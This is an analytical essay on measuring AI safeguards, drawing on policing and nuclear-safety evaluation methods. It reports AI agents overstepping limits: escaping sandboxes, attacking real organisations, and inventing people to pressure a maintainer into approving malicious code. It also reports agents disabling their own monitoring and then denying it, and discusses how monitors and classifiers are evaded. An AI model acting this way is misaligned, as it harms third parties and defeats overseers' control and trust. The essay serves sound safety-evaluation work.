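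Attackers like that may well exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case, a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. But they come from people who sought out Claude for their own purposes, and such people are probably more likely than contractors to include an attacker.

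In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key for its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. In this second gap, the people without the safeguard were a riskier group than other contractors, because they had been willing to steal access. Their rate of misuse would therefore overstate the rate for contractors in general. thezvi thinks they were much more likely to have used the model to train a rival model than to design a weapon.

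The most useful records from the eleven months are probably the red-team conversations. Red-teamers deliberately asked for dangerous content and no classifier blocked the answers, so the transcripts show what Claude says when only its training holds it back. Anthropic could run its classifiers over the transcripts and count how many of the dangerous answers they would have blocked. It could also count the dangerous requests that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which would show how far to trust the look-back. Neither count would show what a red-teamer would have tried after being blocked.

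### Safeguards that everyone assumed were on

The gap is much better evidence about how labs check their safeguards. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open, and later said that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report had a section on universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic was assessing how hard it was to get through the classifiers while 50,000 people were using a route that bypassed them. thezvi now thinks there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers found such a route and did not need a jailbreak.

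A classifier's catch rate hardly matters when attackers can choose a route it doesn't cover. Suppose a classifier covers 97% of all traffic and catches 99% of the attacks in that traffic. About 4% of attacks get through if they are spread evenly across all traffic, but all of them get through if the attackers know which 3% is uncovered and use only that. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would not stop any of these targeted attacks, and red-team tests on a covered route would never reveal the gap.

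A simple check would have found the gap quickly. Each day, a lab can send a harmless request known to trigger the classifier through every route and raise an alarm if it gets an answer. At the average pace of the contractors' traffic, a daily check would have limited the gap to about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million. The check has to test whether the request was blocked, not whether the classifier reported a problem, because Anthropic's flag had suppressed the reports as well. It also covers only the routes the lab has listed. The February report omitted the human feedback platforms from its assessment, and this list might have omitted them too.

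Anthropic says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company has since widened its monitoring of agents that its staff use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

Known gaps are a biased sample of all gaps. Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents because one of them deleted other people's jobs. If labs mostly find gaps when something goes wrong, unprotected systems will look more dangerous than they are. They will look safer than they are if labs publish only the gaps that turned out to be harmless. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so nobody can say which bias is larger.

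### When the police are missing

Police researchers have studied missing protection for decades, and their results also depend on whether people noticed. In the best-known study, the police in Kansas City, Missouri, deliberately stopped routine patrols in five of one district's 15 beats for a year from October 1972. Officers entered those five beats only to answer calls. Five other beats kept their usual patrols, and five got two to three times as many. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) reported that crime, fear of crime and satisfaction with the police hardly differed between the three groups. Of 648 statistical comparisons, 40 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 32.

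The city could run this experiment because it removed only one layer of protection, and officers still came when someone called. The main objection to the result, made by the operations researcher Richard Larson in 1975, is that officers answering calls kept the police almost as visible in the "unpatrolled" beats as before. An earlier attempt, begun in July 1972, broke down within weeks because officers did not keep to the plan.

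The experiment was also small. If annual crime in similar beats typically varies by 20%, a comparison of five beats with five others is likely to miss any effect smaller than about 35%. Sherman and Weisburd made a similar complaint in 1995 and ran a larger trial in Minneapolis, with extra patrols at 55 of 110 small, high-crime places. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%, an effect that the Kansas City experiment could easily have missed.

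Police strikes remove more protection, and everybody knows about them. When the Montreal police walked out for about 16 hours in October 1969, robbers held up at least half a dozen banks and crowds looted shops in the city centre. But taxi drivers had planned a protest against a rival company for the same day, and some of the violence came from that. Longer strikes do not always have such dramatic results. *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) looked at strikes in 11 American cities in the 1970s and found no consistent rise in reported crime.

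Pfuhl's result is hard to interpret because some victims don't report crimes during a strike, and the officers who remain may record less. A strike can therefore remove both the protection and the record of what happened without it, as Anthropic's flag did. In many strikes, supervisors or officers from elsewhere also kept some patrols going. Strikes are still informative in a way that the contractors' gap was not, because potential offenders know that the protection has gone. If Anthropic had told its contractors in May 2025 that their conversations had no classifiers, the record of the next eleven months would be more informative, but collecting it would have been much more dangerous.

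Strikes may also start because of trouble in the city, in which case their timing depends on the risk. Di Tella and Schargrodsky avoided this problem in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004) by studying protection that was added for an unrelated reason. In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police guards at every Jewish and Muslim institution to prevent another bombing, so car theft did not affect which streets got them.

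Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected car theft records for 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, including 37 blocks with a guarded building. They found that thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 0.08 a month per block relative to the others, a drop of roughly 75%, but found no clear effect even one or two blocks away.

The thieves may have moved to other blocks. Donohue, Ho and Leahy reanalysed the data in 2013 and argued that it fits displacement at least as well as a real fall in crime. The guards prevented about three thefts a month across the 37 blocks, or 15 between August and December. If the thieves had instead stolen those cars elsewhere in the three neighbourhoods, spread evenly, thefts on each unguarded block would have risen by only about 3%, too little to detect.

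After the London bombings of July 2005, the police increased their presence in the central boroughs by about a third for six weeks. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, found that crime there fell by about 11% relative to outer London, and rose again when the extra officers left. This later rise makes it less likely that the fall was a coincidence, although the bombings also changed how many people travelled into the centre. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent is a temporary extra safeguard, such as additional human review during a security alert. The lab can compare the weeks before, during and after it without dropping below its normal level of protection.

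### Just above and just below a threshold

A fixed rule can create a comparison without any accident. Blocking classifiers, like monitors, usually act when a score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the classifier blocks an action that scores 0.801 and allows one that scores 0.799, although the two are probably almost equally dangerous. Regression discontinuity, a method that economists and psychologists have long used, compares outcomes just above such a line with outcomes just below it. If $S$ is the score, $c$ the threshold and $Y$ what happens afterwards, the effect at the threshold is

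$$\tau_c = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S=s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S=s].$$

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used the method in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a study of 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software automatically hid or deleted comments that scored above certain thresholds for breaking its rules. The researchers tested whether this changed what people wrote next.

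Facebook can also remove a comment for other reasons, such as a user complaint, so the threshold did not decide every case. The study therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in outcomes at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments removed. In an invented example, Facebook removes 30% of comments just below the threshold and 90% of those just above it, and the average number of later rule-breaking comments drops from 0.20 to 0.17. That drop of 0.03 comes from only the 60% of comments whose removal depends on the threshold, so each of those removals prevents an average of 0.03/0.6, or 0.05, later violations.

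Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that in threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the conversation. The person whose comment Facebook had deleted also broke the rules less, and this effect outlasted any reduction in how much they commented. Hiding a comment had only small effects that could have been due to chance. The study measured rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so people who learned to phrase insults in ways the software missed would also appear to have improved.

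An AI lab could use the same design to find out whether its agents give up, ask for permission, or look for a way around a block. The lab would need a lot of data close to the threshold. Suppose there are 200 sessions just above the threshold and 200 just below, and a later precursor event occurs in 9% of the first group and 15% of the second. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be chance. Including scores further from the threshold would add sessions, but the two groups would be less alike.

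The comparison also fails if agents can control which side of the threshold they land on. An agent that has learned what the classifier blocks might reword its commands until they score 0.79. The lab can check for this by counting sessions at each score, because the count should not jump at the threshold. A pile-up just below the threshold would invalidate the comparison, but it would also be an important finding because it would suggest that agents are evading the classifier.

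Regression discontinuity is safe because it uses only actions that the lab was already willing to allow. For the same reason, it cannot show what the classifier prevents in the most dangerous cases, since every action that scores 0.99 is blocked and there are no similar actions that went ahead. The effect of blocking may be very different at the threshold than at higher scores. If 2% of actions that score 0.80 would do harm and 60% of those that score 0.99 would, a study at the threshold could find that blocking prevents little harm, even though it prevents a great deal at higher scores. A well-disguised act of sabotage might score close to 0.80, but such acts would be too rare there to change the average.

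Moving the threshold extends the comparison a little. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic consulted experts, redrew the line between harmful and permitted biology, and retrained its Fable 5 model's classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Requests between the old line and the new one went from blocked to allowed on a known date, so Anthropic could compare what users did with them before and after. But this comparison covers only requests that Anthropic chose to allow because its experts had judged them safe.

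## Incident reviews and replays

A lab can learn from past failures without putting anyone at new risk. It can search old records for failures that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did after finding its classifier gap. It can also replay a known failure by re-running it in a sealed copy of the original environment with the safeguard changed. A replay is the closest a lab can get to Holland's light switch, because it restarts the same agent from the same point.

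### Searching old transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own old cybersecurity tests for incidents. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, the three incidents Anthropic first found spanned 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and four of those six runs hit the same organisation. The earliest of the three dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. A fourth incident, found later, dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

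The search missed it because Anthropic overlooked a set of runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, despite meaning to scan all such runs. Staff came across the overlooked runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, leaving 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

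Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check. Four out of four is compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would help little. If staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million and found no incidents, the full set could still contain 472,000 by the rule of three. Anthropic would learn more by planting a few dozen invented incidents before the first stage and counting how many came out of the second.

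A quick review can also get the cause wrong. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September it had concluded instead that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It had shown fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from one incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of cases. The diagnosis matters because cutting off the internet fixes a configuration error, but a model that explains away evidence also needs safeguards in places where it has to be online.

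### How AISI found its incident

AISI noticed its own incident within days. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026 its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, all since 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

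General security monitoring raised the alert after the fact. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. OpenAI had comparable gaps. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes how the company missed signs of suspicious behaviour.

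The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic's count went from zero to four in a few weeks of searching, although all four incidents had happened before the search began.

### Why these counts give no deployment rate

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Few customers ask an AI to break into a simulated network, as AISI did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

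The 43 runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left. The model may therefore have started this behavior on its own fewer than nine times.

Anthropic's rate of 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, looks more reassuring, but the total may include many runs in which Claude never had a working connection and so could not attack anyone. Both figures measure how often a model misbehaved under particular test conditions. To turn either into a deployment rate, a lab would need to know how often such conditions arise in real work and how often its safeguards miss misbehavior there. These tests could not measure that miss rate because the main safeguards were off.

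### Running safeguards over an old failure

After an incident, a lab can feed the transcript to the safeguards that were missing and see whether they react. Anthropic did this for its first three incidents, which involved Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | would block | would block | would block |
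| Classifier for coding agents, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% flagged | would flag the incident |

The best-looking result, in the first row, is partly misleading. The cyber classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved model too, and evaluators leave them off in such tests because they flag so much. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged over 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. A detection in a replay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on harmless sessions of the same kind.

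The third row contains the most useful warning. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without Mythos 5's written reasoning, the share it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The model was mistaken about its situation, and its reasoning had misled the monitor too. A red-team test with attackers who openly planned harm could have missed this weakness.

Scoring a fixed transcript works for a monitor that only reads it afterwards, because the monitor would not have changed what the agent did. It works less well for a safeguard that blocks actions, because the agent would have done something else after the first block, and the rest of the transcript doesn't show what. In a few experiments that restarted the agents after a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often kept trying and was blocked again.

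### Replaying a failure

A full replay takes roughly five steps:

1. Choose a point in the original session, usually just before the harmful action.
2. Rebuild the agent's situation at that point in a sealed environment, with simulated responses in place of real websites.
3. Change one thing, such as adding the new safeguard.
4. Run the agent from there many times with the change and many times without it.
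5. Compare how often harm follows.

The replays without the new safeguard are essential because an agent does not act exactly the same way every time. If the harm recurs in 40% of replays without the safeguard and 10% with it, the safeguard prevents 30 harms per 100 replays. A lab that skipped the replays without the safeguard might assume the harm always recurs, and credit the safeguard with preventing 90.

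OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a replay test of a new monitoring system. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model acted against its instructions in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the work and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

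OpenAI does not give the number of environments or the share of actions caught. If the replays contained only ten misaligned actions and none of the misses was severe, the new system could still be letting through severe ones 26% of the time. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the model might not attempt the same thing in every replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments. Some replays may therefore have contained nothing to catch. The replays are a reasonable basis for restoring limited, monitored access, but they provide too little evidence to estimate a miss rate.

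AISI's October 2026 replays changed the information the model had about its target. When a session becomes too long for a model's memory, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications, with a simulator in place of the internet.

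Mythos 5 went on to prepare or attempt the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with about four clarifications, it said more often than not, when the researchers stopped and asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models compared also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended on how the question was worded.

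For control evaluations, this is mainly evidence about instructions. A written rule seems to be a weak safeguard once a model is well into a plan, and good answers about the rule do not show that the model will follow it. In Anthropic's replays of the separate Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A lab that tested only the immediate reminder would overestimate how well such reminders work over a long session.

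### How far a replay carries over

Where a replay starts has a large effect on the result. In AISI's replays, each model inherited a session in which Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack, and several models frequently continued it. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which the models had to start such an attack themselves. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of these runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Part of the gap between the two experiments arises because they count different things. A replay only estimates what happens once an agent has reached a dangerous point, so a lab also needs to know how often agents get there.

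Simulations of similar incidents can also produce different rates. In Anthropic's version, which counted a wider range of severe actions, Opus 5 took at least one such action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they compared, so simulations seem more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

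Evaluation awareness affects replays as it does other tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often recognised the simulation. Rebuilding the scene also involves choices. Even the version with no clarifications differed slightly from what the model saw in July, because the original summary had wrongly described real people with words such as "persona" and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms.

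### Testing a fix on the failures that inspired it

A fix nearly always passes when a lab tests it on the failure that prompted it. For instance, Anthropic built monitors to block sandbox escapes after its incidents, and they reliably catch the behaviour in those incidents. A monitor must pass this test to be useful, but it might still miss the next incident.

In a hypothetical example, a lab studies 20 attacks that its monitor missed and rewrites the monitor's instructions until it catches all 20. The lab then tests the monitor on 20 other attacks that nobody used in the rewriting, and it catches 12. That 60% is a better estimate of how often the monitor will catch new attacks than the 100% on the first set.

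Replaying past incidents can show an improvement by chance, even if the lab has changed nothing. Suppose a monitor misses each attack with 20% probability. If the lab collects the missed attacks and replays them, the same monitor will catch about 80% of them, and its catch rate on those attacks will appear to have risen from 0% to 80%. Replaying the attacks through both the old and new monitors corrects for this, but the new monitor still has the advantage of having been designed around known cases.

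The lab can avoid that problem by setting aside some incidents before anyone designs the fix and using them only for the final test. It should divide the cases by incident, not by run. The four Opus 4.7 runs all attacked the same company, so a monitor designed on two of them and tested on the other two would in effect be tested on the cases that inspired it. It also makes sense to reserve the latest incidents for the test, since the fix will have to deal with future ones.

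No single lab has many incidents to hold back for testing. If Anthropic had held back two of its four and the new monitor had caught both, the monitor's miss rate could still be as high as 78%. Labs could use each other's incidents, since OpenAI, Meta and Google have had similar ones. But an incident can't serve as a held-out test once a monitor's designers have seen it. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, so anyone can now tune a monitor to it. METR is receiving transcripts from both Anthropic and AISI, and an outside body in that position could keep a private set for testing.

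A good result is also more convincing when nobody was trying to improve the measurement. Anthropic built 12 new scenarios that tempt models into biased reasoning, and its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did best on them, although Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely while training them. Anthropic has since added simulations of the incidents to its standard tests before release, so good results from future models on those simulations will be weaker evidence.

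### Scoring near misses

One action that OpenAI's new safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI listed the case as low-severity, which fairly describes the outcome, but no safeguard prevented the damage.

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that searches nuclear plants' reports of faults and mishaps for precursors to an accident. Its analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark whatever failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity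 in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had leaked through the cavity, but the Commission put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

If safeguards 1 to $k$ still stood between an event and serious damage, its score is

$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{event}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that safeguard $i$ fails, given the event and the failure of the safeguards before it. In AISI's worst case, the main remaining safeguard was a stranger who happened to be careful. If 1 in 20 maintainers would have approved the code and 1 in 10 approvals would have led to serious harm, the score is 1 in 200. With 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, it is 1 in 10. Nobody knows which is nearer, so an honest score would be a range. Either value would still put the event far above a forbidden file access that two more safeguards would almost certainly have contained.

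Replays can supply some of the missing probabilities. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the same model from that point, it backed down in only about 5% of replays. The good outcome was mostly luck, though a reviewer who saw only the original run might credit the model's judgement. A score for this near miss should reflect the roughly 95% of replays in which the model didn't back down.

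The nuclear method would be much less exact for AI. Reactor engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, a detailed model of each plant, and an agreed definition of serious damage. A lab has few measured failure rates, its safeguards may fail together, and an agent may look for the weakest one. Federal rules require American plants to report such faults, whereas many of the AI incidents of 2026 came to light only because a developer decided to search. The evidence would probably support sorting AI near misses no more finely than by powers of ten, but this would still help labs decide which ones to investigate first.

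### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

The nuclear programme also scores periods when a safeguard was out of action and nothing went wrong. The score is the extra probability of damage during that period. For example, if the six-division lab's monitor stops 90% of catastrophes that would otherwise occur at 1 per million sessions, turning it off adds 0.9 catastrophes per million sessions. If it is off in one division for four weeks without anyone noticing, that division's 40,000 sessions add a 3.6% chance of a catastrophe.

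In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and one of the agents later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents were doing routine coding work at the time, and the cause is still unknown, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

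The calculation for the six-division lab would understate the risk in such cases, because it assumes that the sessions without monitoring are typical, and a session in which the agent has just weakened its monitor is not. Even if only 1 in 1,000 such agents would cause a catastrophe, a single case would reach the nuclear threshold for a significant precursor.

These cases also undermine other kinds of evidence about safeguards, because a measure recorded as on may be off. Suppose a new layer in a stepped-wedge rollout cuts precursor events from 20 a week to 10, but is off in a random 20% of the sessions that should have it. The lab would count 12 events a week and conclude that the layer prevents 8 instead of 10. The lab can also overestimate safety if agents tend to switch a monitor off just before misbehaving. The monitor's flags would fall while misbehaviour stayed the same, and a lab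 relying on those flags would think its agents had improved.

A lab can guard against this by recording whether the safeguard produced a result in each session, in a log that its agents cannot alter. It can then compare the list of sessions that ran with the list of sessions the safeguard checked. Any session missing from the second list should count as unprotected in the analysis, and someone should find out why it is missing.

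## Rating schemes from policing evaluation

In 1996 the US Justice Department was spending more than $3 billion a year on local crime prevention, and Congress asked for an independent review of whether the programmes worked. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland reviewed more than 500 evaluations. Some were randomised trials, but others only compared crime before and after a programme began, so counting the favourable studies would have given them all the same weight. Sherman's team scored each study from 1 to 5 for how well it supported a causal claim. Their 1997 report also included a simple rule for turning the scores into a verdict on each programme.

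A clean record, a red-team result and a stepped-wedge rollout likewise give a lab evidence of unequal strength. Criminologists have argued about their rating schemes for nearly thirty years, so most of the faults a lab would inherit by borrowing one are already known.

### The Maryland Scale

Sherman's scores became the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, or Maryland Scale. British reviewers of economic policy use an adjusted version. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, from the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, describes this version as generally a little stricter than the original.

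| Level | Original scale (1997) | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correlation between the programme and crime at one point in time | Treated against untreated, or before against after, with no adjustment |
| 2 | Before against after, or a comparison group that may not be similar | The same comparisons, adjusted for other factors |
| 3 | Similar units with and without the programme | Before and after, in both a treated group and a comparison group |
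| 4 | Many units with and without the programme, adjusted for other factors | Something close to chance decided who got the programme |
| 5 | Random assignment | Random assignment, with balanced groups, harmless dropout and little or no spill-over |

In the six-division lab, a one-off comparison of monitored and unmonitored divisions is level 1. Counting precursor events in one division before and after it gets a monitor is level 2 on the original scale, but only level 1 on the stricter one unless the analyst adjusts for other changes. Also tracking a similar unmonitored division over the same weeks raises the study to level 3. If a lottery decides which divisions get the monitor, the study can reach level 5.

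The two versions differ most at level 4. A comparison of 100 cities with many control variables could reach level 4 on the original scale, but only 2 or 3 on the stricter one. The study of police guards in Buenos Aires would reach level 4 on both, because the choice of streets to guard depended on a bombing, not on car theft.

Under Sherman's rule, a programme is rated as working if at least two studies at level 3 or above found a statistically significant benefit and most of the remaining evidence agrees. It is rated as not working if at least two such studies showed it was ineffective and most of the remaining evidence agrees. It is rated as promising if one study at level 3 or above was favourable and most of the remaining evidence agrees. The effects of all other programmes are rated as unknown. The 1997 report listed extra patrols at crime hot spots as working, and gun buybacks and the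 DARE drug education programme as not working.

The rule does not depend on the size of the effect. A monitor that cut precursor events by 5% in two large studies would count as working, just like one that cut them by 95%. An official choosing between crime programmes can look up the effect size separately, but a lab that relied only on the rating could deploy a dangerous model with a monitor that hardly helps.

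The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database rates programmes in a similar way. Two reviewers score up to three of the most rigorous evaluations of a programme, and the database then labels the programme effective, promising, or without effect. The reviewers also consider how faithfully staff delivered the programme, which Sherman's levels do not cover. But CrimeSolutions accepts only evaluations with a comparison condition, so an ordinary red-team test would not qualify.

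### Criticisms of the Maryland Scale

*Introducing EMMIE* (Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, 2015) points out that the scale measures only internal validity. A trial of security cameras in one town's car parks can score 5 even if cameras would fail in the next town. *Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (Farrington, Gottfredson, Sherman and colleagues, 2002) explains that the scale's developers wanted a simple measure of internal validity that was easy to communicate. They accepted that it had weaknesses, such as treating every kind of experimental unit alike, but warned that improvements might make it less simple.

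Another complaint is that a strong design can earn a high score even if the researchers carried it out badly. The police training trial in Louisville would get a 5 for its design because it was randomised, although it had only three groups to randomise. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth addresses this by scoring design and execution separately. A randomised trial always gets 5 for design. It gets 5 for execution only if the randomisation succeeded, dropouts did not bias the result, and the treatment did not spill over to the control group. One severe failure lowers the execution score to 4, and two or more lower it to 3. Preparing for Life, an Irish programme for new parents, scored 5 for design and 3 for execution. Its control community was not randomly assigned, the report on it did not discuss dropouts, and neighbours could have shared the advice they received.

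The scale has also fallen behind newer methods. Niskanen Center's *Updating the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2025), a notice from a Washington think tank, announced a talk by Sarah Tahamont and Greg Midgette of the University of Maryland, where the scale began. The notice included no new levels but said the field's methods "have outgrown the scale's usefulness". A later version, Niskanen Center's *Webinar* (2025), replaced that remark with a milder one about rethinking how to inform policymakers.

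The British guide is a partial update. It puts regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, at level 4. But it has no entry for synthetic controls or stepped-wedge rollouts, so a rater has to decide which listed method they most resemble. It also classes impact modelling as impossible to score. A lab that multiplies an attempt rate by a miss rate and an average harm is probably doing impact modelling, so its estimate would have no level, however good its inputs.

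Hope (2005), in *Pretend It Doesn't Work*, made the most serious accusation, that the scale is biased against measures that act on whole communities. His case study was the Priority Estates Project, an English scheme to improve the management of public housing estates. Hope argued that strict use of the scale can make such schemes look like failures when they may have worked. He blamed the research methods less than the way the scale leads people to interpret results.

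One case cannot show how common such errors are, but a simple example shows how they could arise. Suppose a scheme works, and each of two independent studies has a 50% chance of detecting its effect. There is a 25% chance that both find a significant benefit and the same chance that neither does. If reviewers treat a non-significant result as proof of ineffectiveness, they are as likely to rate the scheme "doesn't work" as "works". Community schemes are vulnerable to this error because researchers can usually study only a few neighbourhoods.

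A lab with six divisions is in the same position, especially if it counts catastrophes, which are too rare for a study to detect even a perfect monitor's effect. The lab can avoid this mistake by reporting the range of effects consistent with each study's data. If that range runs from no benefit to a 100% reduction, the study was uninformative, and the lab should not record it as a failure.

### EMMIE

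Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, who work at University College London, designed EMMIE to give officials more of what they need to know. It has five dimensions:

- Effect: how much the measure changes the outcome, including major side effects.
- Mechanism: how the measure produces that effect.
- Moderators: the conditions in which it works better or worse.
- Implementation: what people have to do to put it in place, and what tends to go wrong.
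- Economic cost: what it costs, and ideally who pays.

Each dimension has a quality score from 0 to 4. For mechanism, a review that treats the measure as a black box gets 0, and one that states a broad theory gets 1. A detailed theory gets 2, precise predictions get 3, and a test of those predictions against data collected for the purpose gets 4. Johnson and colleagues recommend publishing the scores as a profile rather than combining them into a single number.

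Security cameras in car parks might reduce crime by helping the police catch thieves, scaring thieves away, or reminding drivers to lock their cars. Each of these mechanisms leaves different evidence. If the police never identified an offender on the footage, for instance, the cameras cannot have reduced crime by getting thieves caught. The mechanism also affects where cameras will work, because a hidden camera can't scare or remind anyone.

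The same reasoning applies to a monitor for AI agents. If precursor events halve after a lab installs the monitor, but reviewers never acted on any of its flags, the drop did not come from reviewers stopping agents that the monitor flagged. The agents may have held back because they knew about the monitor, or staff may have written better instructions that month. If the lab can't tell which, it has little basis for predicting whether the drop will persist with the next model.

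Johnson and colleagues wrote the scheme for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, though they thought it could rate single studies with slight changes. They doubted that any single study could get full marks on every dimension. They also expected existing reviews to score lower on the other four dimensions than on effect, and had begun to find this, because the primary studies often lack the information needed. For example, one review looked for evidence of the process behind "broken windows" policing, in which tackling minor disorder makes residents less afraid and more willing to deter crime together. It found no support for that process, but very few studies had tested it.

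The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses EMMIE in an online toolkit that summarises systematic reviews of crime reduction measures. Its *About the crime reduction toolkit and EMMIE framework* says the toolkit shows both a measure's impact on crime and the strength of the evidence for that impact. One entry close to the subject of rare, severe harm is *Multi-agency interventions to address radicalisation*, which covers partnerships between the police and other organisations. It reports "no overall change" and rates the evidence for this as strong. It also rates the evidence on implementation as strong and the evidence on mechanism as low, and it has no information on moderators or cost.

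EMMIE's quality score for effect mostly reflects how the reviewers searched, how they combined results, and whether they checked for bias. A careful review of very little evidence can score well, so a reader could easily misread "strong" as meaning that many good studies found no effect. There may have been very little evidence here, because the 2023 evidence map described below includes a review of the same kind of partnership that found very few eligible studies. An AI scheme should rate the quality of a review and the amount of evidence in it separately.

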